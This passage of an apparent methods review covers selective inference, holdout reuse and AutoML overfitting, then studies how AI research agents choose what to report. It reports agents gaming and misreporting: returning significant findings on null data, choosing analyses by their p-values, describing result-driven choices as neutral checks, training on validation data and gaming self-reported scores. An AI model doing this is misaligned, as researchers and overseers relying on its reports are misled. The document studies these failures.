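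Banerjee (2026), in *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection*, simulated 50 variables whose true means were all zero and reported a 95% confidence interval for the mean of the variable with the largest sample mean. Using the same 400 observations to choose the variable and compute the interval gave 28% coverage, which matches the exact value of 0.975^50. Using 200 observations to choose the variable and the other 200 to compute the interval gave 95% coverage.

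Splitting the sample reduces power both in the search for an outcome and in the test that follows. With half of the 2,000 people in the employment trial, the expected t-statistic falls from 2.8 to about 2.0, so even a test of the right outcome detects the effect only 51% of the time. Suppose that only one of 18 independent outcomes responds to the programme and the analyst picks the one with the largest t-statistic in the first half. That will be the right outcome a little less than half the time, so the overall chance of detecting the effect is about 23%, compared with 42% for the Bonferroni correction on the full sample. An analyst who can list the candidate outcomes in advance is therefore better off correcting for all of them on the full sample, and splitting is mainly useful when no such list exists.

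The result also depends on how the data are split. Two analysts with the same data and the same method can draw different halves, choose different outcomes and reach different conclusions. Someone who tries ten splits and reports the best result has added another selection step. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents this, but the chosen split is still arbitrary.

Some data are hard to split into one part for selection and another for inference. Neighbouring months or districts are related, so a random half of them isn't independent of the rest. In a small sample, the part reserved for inference may contain nobody from the subgroup selected in the first part. This happened when Neufeld and colleagues used a program to divide 200 simulated observations into groups. Some groups had no observations in the reserved data, so the only valid interval for them ran from minus infinity to infinity.

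Data carving recovers some of the lost power. The analyst searches one part of the data but tests on all of it, after correcting for what the search used. Fithian and colleagues proved that under general conditions this is more powerful than splitting. However, the correction again requires a known selection rule, and an agent's search doesn't have one, so data carving can't be used there.

Data thinning keeps the freedom to search in any way and splits each number instead of the sample. Suppose a ministry has one published estimate for each of 18 regions and no records of individuals. If it divides the regions into two halves and picks the best region from one half, the other half contains no information about that region. But it can split each estimate Y, which has a known standard error σ, by drawing random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ/2:

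- search part = Y/2 + noise
- test part = Y/2 − noise

The two parts are independent if Y is normal. With an estimate of 5 points and noise of 0.6, the parts are 2.5 + 0.6 = 3.1 and 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9. Doubling them gives two separate estimates, 6.2 and 3.8, each with a standard error 1.4 times the original. The ministry can pick the best region using the search parts, then test it using that region's test part. It can also change the proportions of the split to put more of the information into the search or the test.

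Thinning works only if the analyst knows the type of distribution and, for normal data, the variance. Neufeld and colleagues tried it on gene counts from blood cells that were all of one type, so a valid method should have given evenly spread p-values. The p-values were somewhat too small, probably because the counts didn't follow the assumed distributions.

Thinning can't split a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether a person has a job, into two independent parts. Data fission handles such cases by letting the parts be dependent, as long as the analyst knows the distribution of the test part given the search part. The analyst can still run any search on the search part. But the effect of interest can be hard to extract from that conditional distribution, and standard software can't do it.

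Adding noise to the data used in the search can also protect results without a formal split. Banerjee proved that for any search, the chance that an interval misses its target is at most the nominal error rate plus a leakage term, which measures how much the choice reveals about the data used for the test. Splitting the data makes this term zero. In the simulation with 50 means, giving the search only noisy versions of the means, with noise five times their standard error, restored coverage to 93%.

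The bound itself is much more pessimistic, since Banerjee's formula guarantees only about 25% coverage for that amount of noise. It also requires that the search use only the noisy summary, so it offers no useful protection when an agent has the files. A researcher could instead give the agent only a table of 18 noisy estimates to choose from, but then the agent couldn't inspect the records, find coding errors or construct a better outcome.

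Plain splitting is therefore the correction that best fits an agent with an open-ended request. Gunsilius and colleagues object that it restricts the agent's flexibility. The agent does have data on fewer people, but it can explore that data as freely as before. Because the agent produces code, the researcher can run the chosen analysis on the reserved data without reinterpreting it, provided the code contains every step, including any exclusions the agent made by hand. The agent must also have no access to the reserved data, and the guarantee covers only one use. If the agent learns that its result failed on the reserved data and tries again, those data have become part of the search.

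## AutoML, validation scores and the wearing out of holdout data

Machine-learning researchers rely heavily on reserved data, but they routinely break the rule against using it twice. They score many models on the same cases, keep the best one and often publish its score. AutoML software automates this kind of search, so it is useful for studying how far a model's score on reused data differs from its performance on new data.

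### How an AutoML system searches

Suppose the employment office wants to forecast which applicants will still be jobless in a year. It gives the program a table of past applicants, names the column to predict and sets a time limit. The program has to choose a learning algorithm, such as ridge regression or a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees). It also has to choose that algorithm's settings, such as the penalty λ or the depth of the trees. Computer scientists call this joint problem CASH, short for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation. The program looks for the algorithm A and settings s that minimise the cross-validation error

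(1/K) × [error_1(A, s) + … + error_K(A, s)],

where error_k is the error on the kth part of the data after training on the other parts.

Auto-sklearn, which Matthias Feurer and colleagues introduced in 2015, works roughly like this:

1. It fills in missing values, turns categories into numbers and rescales the variables. These steps have settings of their own, which become part of the search.
2. It starts with combinations of algorithm and settings that did well on similar datasets in the past.
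3. It scores each combination on validation data, which are cases that the model did not train on.
4. It fits a second model, the surrogate, to the scores so far. The surrogate predicts the error of untried combinations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
5. It uses these predictions to pick the next combination, scores it, updates the surrogate and continues until time runs out.
6. It combines several good models into an ensemble.

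Steps 4 and 5 are called Bayesian optimisation. A common rule is to try the combination with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far. Suppose the best error so far is 20%. For one combination the surrogate predicts 19.5% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and for another it predicts 20.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the predictions are normally distributed, the expected improvements are 0.50 and 0.57 points, so the program tries the second combination, even though its error will probably be above 20%.

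Auto-sklearn builds its ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever model most improves the validation score of the ensemble's average prediction. AutoGluon, which Amazon researchers released in 2020, spends less effort on tuning settings. It trains a preset list of models, then a second layer that takes the first layer's predictions as inputs. Both programs use validation scores to weight the models in their ensembles, which is a further round of selection.

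### Why the winning score is too high

A validation score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy for a model chosen beforehand. Suppose that 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the program scores each on 1,000 cases. The standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 100 is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner will therefore score about 83%, but it will be right only 80% of the time when the office uses it on next year's applicants.

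The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 85%. Adding validation cases shrinks the excess faster, and with 100 candidates and 10,000 cases, the winner scores 81%. Real candidates also tend to be wrong about the same people, which reduces the excess. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the winner scores about 81% even on 1,000 cases.

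All the candidates here are equally good, so the office loses no accuracy by using the winner, but it gets a wrong estimate of how accurate its forecasts will be. When the candidates differ in quality, noise in the scores can also lead the program to pick a worse model than one it has already tried.

### Nested cross-validation

Researchers can use cross-validation to choose a model or to assess one. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Mervyn Stone with first separating the two uses clearly. Many researchers later used a single set of scores for both.

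The consequences were obvious in genetics because a study might measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Some researchers used all the data to pick the genes that best separated two groups of patients, then cross-validated only the final prediction rule. In 2002, Ambroise and McLachlan showed on two published datasets that rules with an apparent error of zero no longer had zero error when the genes were chosen again in each round of cross-validation.

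Tuning the settings causes a milder version of the same bias. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 patients and 6,000 genes. The two groups of patients did not differ, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. When they tuned one type of classifier by ten-fold cross-validation, the cross-validation error at the best setting averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For a second type, it averaged 41.7%.

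Choosing among algorithms adds to the bias from tuning each one. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* compares ten classification methods on real gene data and describes the effect of reporting only the best method as "drastic".

Nested cross-validation solves this by assessing the whole search. The office would divide its 2,000 applicants into five groups of 400, set one group aside, and run the complete AutoML search, including any choice of variables, on the other 1,600. It would then score the winner on the 400. It would repeat this for each group and average the five scores. The five searches may choose five different models, so the average measures how well this way of building a model works, much as Hoover and Perez measured a whole variable search by simulation.

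In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation estimated an error rate of 54.2% on pure noise, where the true rate was 50%, and 35.3% when some genes mattered and the true rate was 32.0%. They attribute the excess to training on 39 patients instead of 40. That can't explain the excess on pure noise, where a smaller training set doesn't make a classifier worse than chance. A likelier reason is that leaving out one patient from two equal groups puts that patient's group in the minority, which biases the prediction towards the wrong group.

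An office could assess a research agent in the same way by starting five fresh sessions, each with a different 1,600 applicants. At the $1.68 a session that Miao and colleagues paid, this would cost about $8. The sessions must not share memory, and the agent in each session must not see the 400 people whose outcomes it will predict.

### How often tuning backfires

Nested cross-validation corrects the reported score, but the program may still have chosen a poor model. Cawley and Talbot warned in 2010 that a search can overfit the validation score. In their synthetic data, the validation score kept improving while accuracy on new data fell, but they had little evidence of this from real data.

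In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs that had both validation and test scores. At each point in a run, the incumbent is the model with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to then. To compare runs, Schneider et al. divide overtuning by the largest improvement tuning had achieved over the first model tried.

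For example, suppose the default settings give a true error of 25%, a later incumbent reaches 20%, and the final one has 21%. Overtuning is one percentage point, and relative overtuning is 1/5 because one point of the five-point improvement was lost. A relative overtuning above 1 means the final model is worse than the default.

About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and in 70% relative overtuning was below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, meaning that tuning ended with a worse model than it started with. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning hardly improved on the default at any stage, because the ratio is unstable there. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs.

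Overtuning is mainly a danger with small datasets. In an analysis of 14,400 runs, the odds of any overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 observations than with 500. Replacing a single validation split with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by about 38%. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple penalised regression. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the increase levelled off after roughly three-quarters of the 500 trials.

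Schneider and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation, which directs its search towards good validation scores, overtuned slightly more often than random search but by a smaller amount. One of the two Bayesian optimisers they tested also found models that did better on new data. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports that validation and test results improved together over 200 trials for all the search methods it compared. In an earlier study of 118 datasets, setting aside extra data just to choose the final model made the results worse because it left less data for the search.

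### Testing the best of many models

Forecasters often can't repeat the search on fresh data. An economist who has compared 100 ways of predicting unemployment over the same 30 years has only that one history to work with. Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, tests whether the best of the methods compared really beats a simple benchmark.

For each model k and each month t, let d_kt be the benchmark's error minus the model's error, and let d̄_k be the average over n months. The test statistic is the best model's advantage,

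V = max over k of √n × d̄_k.

The null hypothesis is that no model has a lower expected error than the benchmark. To find out how large V would be by luck, the economist builds artificial histories by drawing blocks of consecutive months at random from the real one, using the same months for every model. In each artificial history, the economist computes

V* = max over k of √n × (d̄*_k − d̄_k),

where d̄*_k is the model's average advantage in that history. Subtracting d̄_k removes the advantage that the model had in the real data, so the artificial histories show what chance alone does. The p-value is the share of them in which V* is at least as large as V. Using the same months for every model preserves the correlations between models, so 100 near-copies of one model cost much less than 100 different ones.

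Both maxima are taken over every model the economist tried, so the list must be complete. Suppose the winner is 2.5 standard errors better than the benchmark and the models are independent. The p-value is about 0.46 if the calculation includes all 100 models, but 0.03 if the economist remembers only five of them. Adding many poor models raises the p-value, so the test can miss a good one. Peter Reinhard Hansen proposed a modified test in 2005 to reduce this problem.

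A research agent's log can supply the list of models, but the artificial histories are used only to rescore the models on that list. Like the conditional corrections, they leave out models the agent would have tried if the early results had been different.

### A holdout that can answer many questions

Computer scientists call such a search adaptive, because each step depends on earlier results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how quickly it can make a holdout unreliable. Inspired by Freedman's experiment with pure noise, they generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label. Their simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error in size. The analyst then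 classified each case by a vote of the 500 variables with the strongest training correlations.

The resulting classifier was right on over 63% of the cases in each set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. By chance, each chosen variable has a holdout correlation of about 0.015 in the right direction. Together, 500 such variables shift the vote by 500 × 0.015/√500, or 0.34 standard deviations, which puts 63% of cases on the right side.

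Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can only ask the algorithm about averages, such as a classifier's accuracy. For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two figures are close.
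3. Otherwise it returns the holdout figure with noise added and takes one unit off a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much an answer depends on any one person's record. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual holdout cases can't tailor a model to them. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting. When 20 of the variables did matter, the analyst could still build a good classifier.

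The proof allows a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But its constants are large. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, and 95% confidence that every answer is within five points of the truth, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout cases. By a standard inequality, using a fresh holdout for every question would take about 166,000 cases in total. Thresholdout needs less data than fresh holdouts would only beyond roughly 30,000 questions. The experiment worked with 10,000 cases because it used much less noise than the proof requires.

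*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for prediction competitions, such as those hosted by Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard after every submission. The method reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the entrant can't learn from small fluctuations.

Blum and Hardt showed the danger of ordinary leaderboards with an attack that needs no data. An entrant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined entry should score about 61% on the leaderboard and 50% on any other labels. The error of an ordinary leaderboard can therefore grow like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels. The Ladder's error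 is at most of the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3), which barely grows with k.

That guarantee applies to a single account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory that lets 50 parallel agents query the holdout separately would face the same problem.

### Reuse did less harm than theorists feared

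Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition. The rankings hardly changed, because the entrants had not overfitted much. Larger studies later also found little overfitting.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two labelled image datasets that researchers had competed on for about a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best models on the old tests were still the best on the new ones, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that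 the new images were probably slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided that complication by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Most of these had split their test cases at random into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part for the final ranking. Among the top entries, any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets, in one case 400 public and 100 private examples, or splits that weren't random.

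Blum and Hardt had suggested one reason, which is that someone who uses the holdout only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is already following a procedure much like the Ladder algorithm. The attacks in the theoretical papers combine hundreds of tiny chance differences, and few people build models that way.

### Agents that can see a score

A research agent can submit far more models than a person, so the reassuring results might not apply to it. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The agents built models for eight tasks, including predicting income from census data and classifying images, and saw a validation score after each attempt. On all eight tasks, validation scores stayed close to scores on a hidden holdout, over up to several hundred attempts.

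Bertran and colleagues think this is because good strategies are short. They had one model summarise each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no validation data. For 38 of 41 strategies, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it. A summary that short can't carry much information about the quirks of thousands of validation cases.

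They also replaced the score with a single bit indicating whether the agent's model had beaten the previous best. Agents given only this bit did at least as well on the holdout as those that saw full scores. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, only about 14 million sequences of answers are possible. This is few enough to guarantee, with 5,000 validation cases, that the seventh improved model's accuracy is within 4.7 points of its validation score. For a single model fixed in advance, the same inequality gives a margin of 1.9 points.

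The result changed when the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Some agents then trained on the validation cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents working from short summaries failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, so the summary test caught them all. It also wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

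Other work from 2026 is less reassuring, mainly where there is little validation data or the agent scores its own work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. It had just six models on which to validate its methods. Over 34 attempts, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is too few to measure the gap between validation and held-out error reliably, but an error of 0.01 points on six models is clearly overfitting.

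On MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions for agents, each agent must pick a final submission from its own attempts. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing by the true test score instead of the validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain is luck, because the experimenters chose submissions using the same scores that decided the medals. The paper attributes the difference to reuse of the validation data and to agents gaming the scores they report themselves. Bugs can also inflate scores, and so can leakage, in which a model learns from information it would not have in real use.

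*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that validation scores correctly predicted test performance only 72.2% of the time. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that one cause is that agents score different attempts in different ways, which makes the scores hard to compare. It tested strict validation instructions and other remedies, but with too few runs to tell which worked.

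The most reliable arrangement used at least 5,000 validation cases, kept them out of the agent's workspace, and had a separate program do the scoring. An employment office with 2,000 applicants doesn't have that many cases, so it should save a final holdout that the agent can't query at all.

### What a good holdout score leaves open

A clean holdout measures how well a model predicts cases like those in the holdout, and even slightly different cases can lower its performance. In the new image tests, small differences in how people selected the images were probably enough to lower the models' scores by more than ten points. A forecast that works in one region may do worse in another, or in the same region after a recession.

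We can also learn very little about a coefficient from the score. In the lottery trial, 55% of the programme group had jobs after a year, against 50% of the others. A model that includes participation can predict a job for everyone in the programme, but whatever it predicts for the rest, it is right for only half of them, so its overall accuracy is 52.5%. A model that ignores participation can predict a job for everybody and be right just as often. An AutoML system that maximises accuracy therefore gains nothing by keeping participation in the model, although the ministry would care a great deal about the five-point difference.

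Accuracy on a holdout also doesn't justify the choice of outcome. If an agent tries all 18 outcomes in the employment trial and reports the one it can predict best, its predictions may be accurate on the holdout, but the ministry still won't know whether the programme changed that outcome or any of the other 17. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that there is nothing comparable to hold out in experiments that use language models as subjects, where researchers can keep rewording the prompts until an effect appears.

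## How research agents search and what they choose to report

In the validation experiments, the agents had to maximise a score, which researchers could check against a hidden one. An agent asked for a research finding has no such score and must decide what is worth reporting. Researchers have studied how agents decide this by giving them data with no effects, assigning them beliefs, slanting the request, and rerunning them on altered data.

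### False positives when there is nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents 100 simulated datasets from the employment-support trial, with every effect set to zero. The codebook fixed the basic method, a regression of an outcome on the programme and indicators for the trial's four sites. Each agent chose the outcome, the follow-up date, the subgroup and any further controls. The researchers told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was, but they did not ask for a significant result.

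| Agent | Reports with p ≤ 0.05 | Independent tests that would give this rate | Tests the agent counted (median) | Significant reports that open by saying the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 76 | 90 | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 41 | 312 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 | 342 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 15 | 378 | 54% |

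These are error rates for the whole procedure, like the ones Hoover and Perez measured for their variable search. They apply to one combination of model, request and type of data, and a different request could change them a lot. With about 100 runs per agent, the margin of error is at most ten percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between Luna and Opus.

The analyses themselves were sound. In a companion experiment, the researchers ran the programs Luna had written on fresh datasets with no effects. The programs gave a significant result 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, close to the nominal 5%. Almost all of the excess therefore comes from the choice of analysis.

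An analyst who tested 18 independent outcomes and reported the best would reach an error rate of 60%, by the formula behind the third column, 1 − 0.95^k. Opus stayed below that, even though it typically counted 378 tests in its significant reports. If its other sessions searched as widely, a significant result was available in nearly every dataset, and Opus didn't report one almost half the time. So a wide search doesn't by itself produce a high error rate, which also depends on how the agent chooses among its results.

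Sonnet and Opus also often warned the reader. In 65% of its significant reports, Sonnet said in the opening that the finding failed, for instance because it didn't survive a correction for multiple tests. If reports with such warnings aren't counted as false findings, the share of all reports that open with a false finding falls to 26% for Sonnet and 25% for Opus, but only to 72% for Sol and 97% for Luna. A careful reader of the two Claude models' reports would be misled about a quarter of the time, which is still five times the nominal rate.

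Readers can also easily miss the warnings. Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied a multiplicity correction to nearly all of their significant findings, and Luna to 58%, but the agents never returned the corrected p-value as their main result. Only 7 to 25% of the significant reports gave the corrected p-value in the opening. Anyone who copies the main p-values into a table therefore gets the full error rate of 54 to 98%.

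Simulated data might lead agents to behave in ways that real data wouldn't, so the researchers also used three published experiments: a workplace wellness programme, a financial-information video for mothers working in schools, and a survey of consumers. They shuffled the treatment labels in the first two and invented a treatment for the third, which made every true effect zero. They also renamed the variables and removed anything that would identify the studies. Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets.

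Luna's habit produces fewer false findings when the programme has a real effect. In simulated trials where the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, with knock-on effects on hours, earnings and training, Luna always reported a significant result. In 12 of 99 trials, it picked an outcome that the programme hadn't affected. When the effect on employment was 9.6 points, it did so in only one of 99. But a reader doesn't know whether a given trial has a real effect, and Luna's p-value hardly helps, because it is almost always below 0.05 whether or not there is one.

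### How the choices followed the results

The false-positive rates show that agents select results, but not which decisions are responsible. To investigate this, Gunsilius and colleagues used data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of minimum wages, which surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. The study's design, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in employment in Pennsylvania from the change in New Jersey. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna to use this design and report the most statistically compelling finding it could justify.

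On the full data, Luna found that the increase added 2.97 employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Card and Krueger's main estimate was 2.30, with a p-value of 0.055. They counted managers as employees and Luna didn't, one of several small differences between two reasonable analyses.

The researchers then ran Luna 3,000 more times, each time on a random set of 150 restaurants. The analysis with the lowest p-value varied by chance from set to set, so they could check whether Luna's choices varied with it. The two decisions that most affected significance were how to count employees, which had four common options, and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. Luna chose each of these options about 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not.

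Besides significance, a default seems to have influenced Luna's choice of measure. It counted full-time-equivalent staff without managers in 39% of the runs where another measure would have given a lower p-value. The combination of these two influences is hard for a reviewer to spot. GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed each analysis without seeing its results and passed 98.5% of the analyses as methodologically sound, even though the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05.

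The session logs are consistent with this, since nearly all the agents ran some analysis before they wrote a script. The logs probably understate how much the agents compared results, because OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning. AI annotators sorted the steps into categories, which adds some error.

Sol, a stronger model than Luna, behaved much the same way. It returned to its original analysis in 18.1% of the datasets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the original one, and in 8.9% of the others. For Luna the figures were 12.6% and 7.2%. (The same comparison is the basis of a method for correcting an agent's p-value.)

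Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its original analysis in 90.2% of the favourable datasets and 90.4% of the others, so its choice didn't depend on the result. In 97.1% of its sessions, it openly declined to lead with the most compelling finding. In one session, after looking at about 30 results, it explained that picking the smallest p-value "would overstate the evidence".

An agent's own account of its search is a poor guide to whether it chose its finding by looking at the results. In another experiment, Luna received survey data from 46 countries. A fictional think tank that favoured more immigration asked it for a brief on whether immigration erodes public support for the welfare state, led by the most compelling finding. Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions, such as whether governments should provide for the old or the unemployed. After the first regression, it described the rest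 as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But it then chose the question about the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate".

When the researchers reran Luna on random subsets of countries, it picked this analysis in 79 of 500 sessions where the result was at least as significant as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it was less significant. The finding also went against the client's interests. Luna led with it in 13 of 20 reruns for the think tank, and in 11 of 20 for a client that wanted less immigration. In this task, Luna's choice depended on significance and very little on the client's preference.

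### Agents with assigned beliefs

Miao and colleagues found that an earlier model did the opposite. They tested whether an agent's stated beliefs would change its findings, using much the same survey data and three other datasets. The four questions were whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposed personas. In the immigration case, one was a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and thinks immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other was a scientist with the opposite views. Both personas ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

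They ran 20 agents per persona on each question, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten models in each and reviewing the results before planning the next ten. It then chose one of its 100 models as the main finding. Separate AI reviewers rejected reports with serious errors, which left 137 of 160. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field checked 40 of the reports, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31.

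The agents' findings followed their beliefs. When estimating how much support for welfare changes with each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population, pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same question, the gap between the two camps was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real relationship, the agents' gap shrank to 0.8 points, which can only come from the analysis.

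The researchers used the logs to divide the gap into two parts, exploration and selection. In round 1, the opposed agents got nearly the same results on all four questions. Exploration is measured by how much the gap between the agents' average models grew from round 1 to round 10, and selection by how much wider the gap was between the models they finally reported than between their round 10 averages. If the gap were 0.1 points in round 1, 0.9 in round 10 and 2.0 among the final models, exploration would account for 0.8 points and selection for 1.1. Both parts were substantial on every question. The division is a little rough because an agent could pick its final model from any round.

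Exploration influenced results mainly through choices that looked innocent, such as how to measure immigration. A researcher can measure it as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (the net number arriving each year). Models tended to show immigration reducing support for welfare when they used stocks and increasing it when they used flows. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows as anti-immigration agents.

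The agents also interpreted similar results differently. When simple regressions gave small negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent recorded them as a consistent pattern. A pro-immigration agent with nearly identical estimates attributed them to differences between countries and set out to adjust for those differences. Either response is defensible, but an agent that always examines unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones will drift towards its own view, even if it makes no mistakes.

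Miao and colleagues stress that they never asked for a particular result. But they instructed the agent in each round to recall its perspective on the question. In the anti- and pro-immigration personas, they also described the agent as trusting its own judgement about which findings were credible and important. This prompting pushes the agent more strongly than a single mention of a belief would.

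### The belief effect disappears in newer models

Four months later, Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. With Sonnet 4.6 they got almost the same result, as 22 of the 37 agents whose reports passed review found a significant effect in the direction of their persona. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. The average gap in z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) between anti- and pro-immigration agents was −4.5 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.4 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.2 for Luna. The two small gaps are in the opposite direction from the personas' views.

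The original data file assigned some respondents to the wrong country. Gunsilius and colleagues rebuilt the file, and Sonnet 4.6 gave similar results on both versions, so this error doesn't explain the failure. The failure is explained by the change of model, although nobody has shown which difference between the models is responsible. Developers may have trained the newer models to ignore irrelevant opinions in a prompt, or the models may recognise this kind of test.

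Gunsilius and colleagues cite *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), in which Owen Queen and James Zou report that most findings about language models weaken or disappear within 15 months of publication. The finding from the persona experiment, which Zou also worked on, lasted about four months. The false-positive rates on null data will probably become outdated just as fast. A published rate for last year's model is therefore weak evidence about this year's, and people who rely on agents would do better to measure the rate for the model they use.

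The persona experiment is still good evidence that an agent can reach opposite conclusions through analyses that reviewers accept, but no longer that current agents do so whenever a user has strong views.

### Asking for a particular conclusion

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared how agents respond to a researcher's stated belief and to an open request for a favourable answer. They gave the same immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5, which fall between the generations already described. Each agent did 20 runs with each of three prompts: a neutral one, one describing a researcher who believes that immigration reduces support for social policy, and one telling the agent to try defensible approaches and select the results closest to that hypothesis.

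The stated belief changed some of the methods but had no detectable effect on the average estimates. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance. This agrees with the failed replication, though the prompt was also weaker than Miao's, which included a reminder in every round.

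The slanted instruction had a much larger effect on one of the agents:

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, slanted | Codex, neutral | Codex, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average share of a run's models that were significant in the hypothesised direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed while its estimates changed little. It rarely reversed them by lowering its standards outright, though three runs did loosen a criterion, including one that relied on a result with a p-value of 0.10. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule for the verdict, such as requiring four of the six survey questions to show a significant negative effect, and ten of the 20 conclusions quoted such a rule. With the slanted prompt, only eight of 20 plans contained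 a rule, and only two conclusions quoted one. Of the 12 slanted runs without a rule, at least ten concluded in support of the hypothesis.

Alizadeh and colleagues seem to draw too sharp a distinction when they conclude that the bias lies in interpretation and not in estimation. Their estimates cover every model that an agent fitted in a run, and Claude Code fitted about 53 per run under the neutral prompt. If roughly a fifth of those are significant in the right direction, the agent already has about ten supporting results to choose from and can reach the desired verdict without changing the overall distribution of estimates. Choosing results this way is ordinary p-hacking, and their experiment shows that a reviewer who compares only the full sets of estimates will miss it.

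The sample is also small, with hand-coded verdicts from 20 runs, and the agents could search the web, where the original study and its reanalyses are easy to find.

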